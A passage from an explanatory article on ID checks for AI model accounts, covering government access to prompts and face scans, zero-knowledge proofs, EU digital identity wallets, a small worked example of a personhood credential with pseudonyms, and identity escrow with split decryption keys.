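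An ID check could also make it easier to find a known person's prompts. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a case in which the FBI had already identified a suspect and used a warrant to get his prompts to xAI's Grok. To hand over someone's prompts, a company has to find the right account, and OpenAI warns people involved in civil lawsuits that it may not be able to do so from a name alone. A name and birth date from a passport would make the search much more reliable.

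Governments might also get records from Persona, whose policy allows it to disclose face scans in response to a warrant or subpoena. Persona mainly uses data centers in the United States and Germany. A dissident's own government probably can't seize the records there, but it may be able to request them through a treaty. Celeste asked whether police could get data about people whom a check had rejected, and Song didn't answer this in the published replies.

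Researchers may need pseudonyms too. Someone who tests a model for flaws can look like an attacker, and because OpenAI allows only one verification per person, a mistaken ban could also apply to their next account. Celeste, who publishes under a pseudonym, wrote that harassment begins whenever an article gets attention. Persona's engineers also faced harassment after Celeste's first article named them. Celeste later removed the names.

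Anonymous users still have alternatives. OpenAI doesn't require an ID for every model, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't need an account. A dissident who won't show ID therefore has to use a weaker model or buy a computer that can run a good one.

### Proving one fact without the rest

Song favors a "double-blind" approach. According to Biometric Update, he said that when Persona has to identify someone, it ideally shouldn't learn what that person is using the service for. The model developer would know what the customer was doing but not who they were.

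A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A founder's phone could hold a digitally signed copy of her passport details and prove that she is over 18 or a US citizen without revealing her name. Such proofs could have helped Anthropic comply with the June 2026 order on foreign persons, though every user would still have needed a suitable digital ID.

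A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official credentials, by the end of 2026. Companies must register what information they intend to request, and users can share one fact and withhold the rest. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept digital IDs, so a founder can't use her wallet to pass either company's current check.

In the wallet's basic design, the phone shows the issuer's digital signature along with the fact being proved. Each signature is unique, so it works like a serial number. If the phone uses a new signature each time, two companies can't compare signatures to find a shared customer, but the issuer could still keep a list of who received each signature, and a company could ask it for the customer's name. Cryptographers who reviewed the design in 2024 recommended a kind of credential that avoids this problem.

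### A personhood credential, step by step

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

This example shows one way to build such a credential, using small numbers. After every calculation with powers, we keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

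1. A founder shows her passport to the issuer, perhaps a government office, which checks that she doesn't already have a credential. Her phone chooses a secret number, 7. The issuer signs the number in a disguised form, so it never sees the 7.
2. OpenAI has a public number, 2. The phone calculates 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Her pseudonym at OpenAI is 13.
3. The phone now has to prove that it knows the secret behind 13. It picks a random number, 4, and sends OpenAI 2⁴ = 16. OpenAI replies with a random challenge, 3.
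4. The phone calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it can subtract 22 and send 3.
5. OpenAI calculates 2³ = 8. It also calculates 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which leaves a remainder of 8. The results match, so the phone passes.
6. With a similar proof, the phone shows that the issuer signed the secret. OpenAI checks that it hasn't banned 13 or already given 13 an account, then lets her in.

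The random 4 hides the 7 because OpenAI sees only their combination. A phone without the secret could prepare a correct answer to only one of the eleven possible challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible.

If Anthropic's public number is 6, the same secret gives her the pseudonym 3 there. With full-sized numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't tell that 13 and 3 belong to the same person.

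With this credential, OpenAI learns that a real person is opening her only account, but not her name, face or nationality. If OpenAI bans her pseudonym, she can't return under a new one, because her secret always produces the same pseudonym. An operator who wants forty accounts needs forty people, just as under OpenAI's current ID rule. The credential could therefore stop networks of accounts about as well as a passport check, without OpenAI or Persona holding passport photos.

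People can get around a credential system by renting someone else's credential, as they can now borrow a passport for an ID check. If OpenAI accepted credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts. A banned customer could also claim to have lost her phone and ask the issuer for a new secret. And the credential doesn't hide a customer's card number or IP address, so a reporter who wanted to stay anonymous would need to hide those separately.

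### Who could unmask the founder?

If the tutoring firm's account sent scam messages, a plain personhood credential would let OpenAI ban the founder but wouldn't help the victim find her. The police could ask the issuer for a list of everyone who holds a credential, but the issuer couldn't tell them which person is 13.

A design called identity escrow adds a way to identify the founder. Her phone encrypts her passport number so that only an outside organization can read it, and proves the number is genuine. OpenAI stores the encrypted number, and the outside organization decrypts it if a court approves. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a credential system with an option like this in 2001.

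| Design | What the model developer learns | Who can connect the account to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Current ID check | Name and birth date, and presumably the ID | The developer |
| EU wallet, basic design, one fact shared | That fact | The developer and the issuer together, if the issuer keeps a list |
| Personhood credential | That the customer is a real person with no other account | Nobody, from the credential alone |
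| Personhood credential with escrow | The same | Whoever holds the decryption key |

The holder of that key would attract hackers and governments. Splitting the key among five organizations, any three of which together could decrypt a number, would make abuse harder. If each independently had a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand, at least three would do so about 0.9% of the time. If each had a 95% chance of complying with a proper court order, at least three would comply 99.9% of the time.

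Those figures hold only if the five organizations decide independently. If they were all in one country, its government could pass a law that forced all five to cooperate, and the reporter would be no safer than if OpenAI had a copy of her passport. Spreading them across several countries would protect her better, but it would slow down the police officer looking for the scammer.
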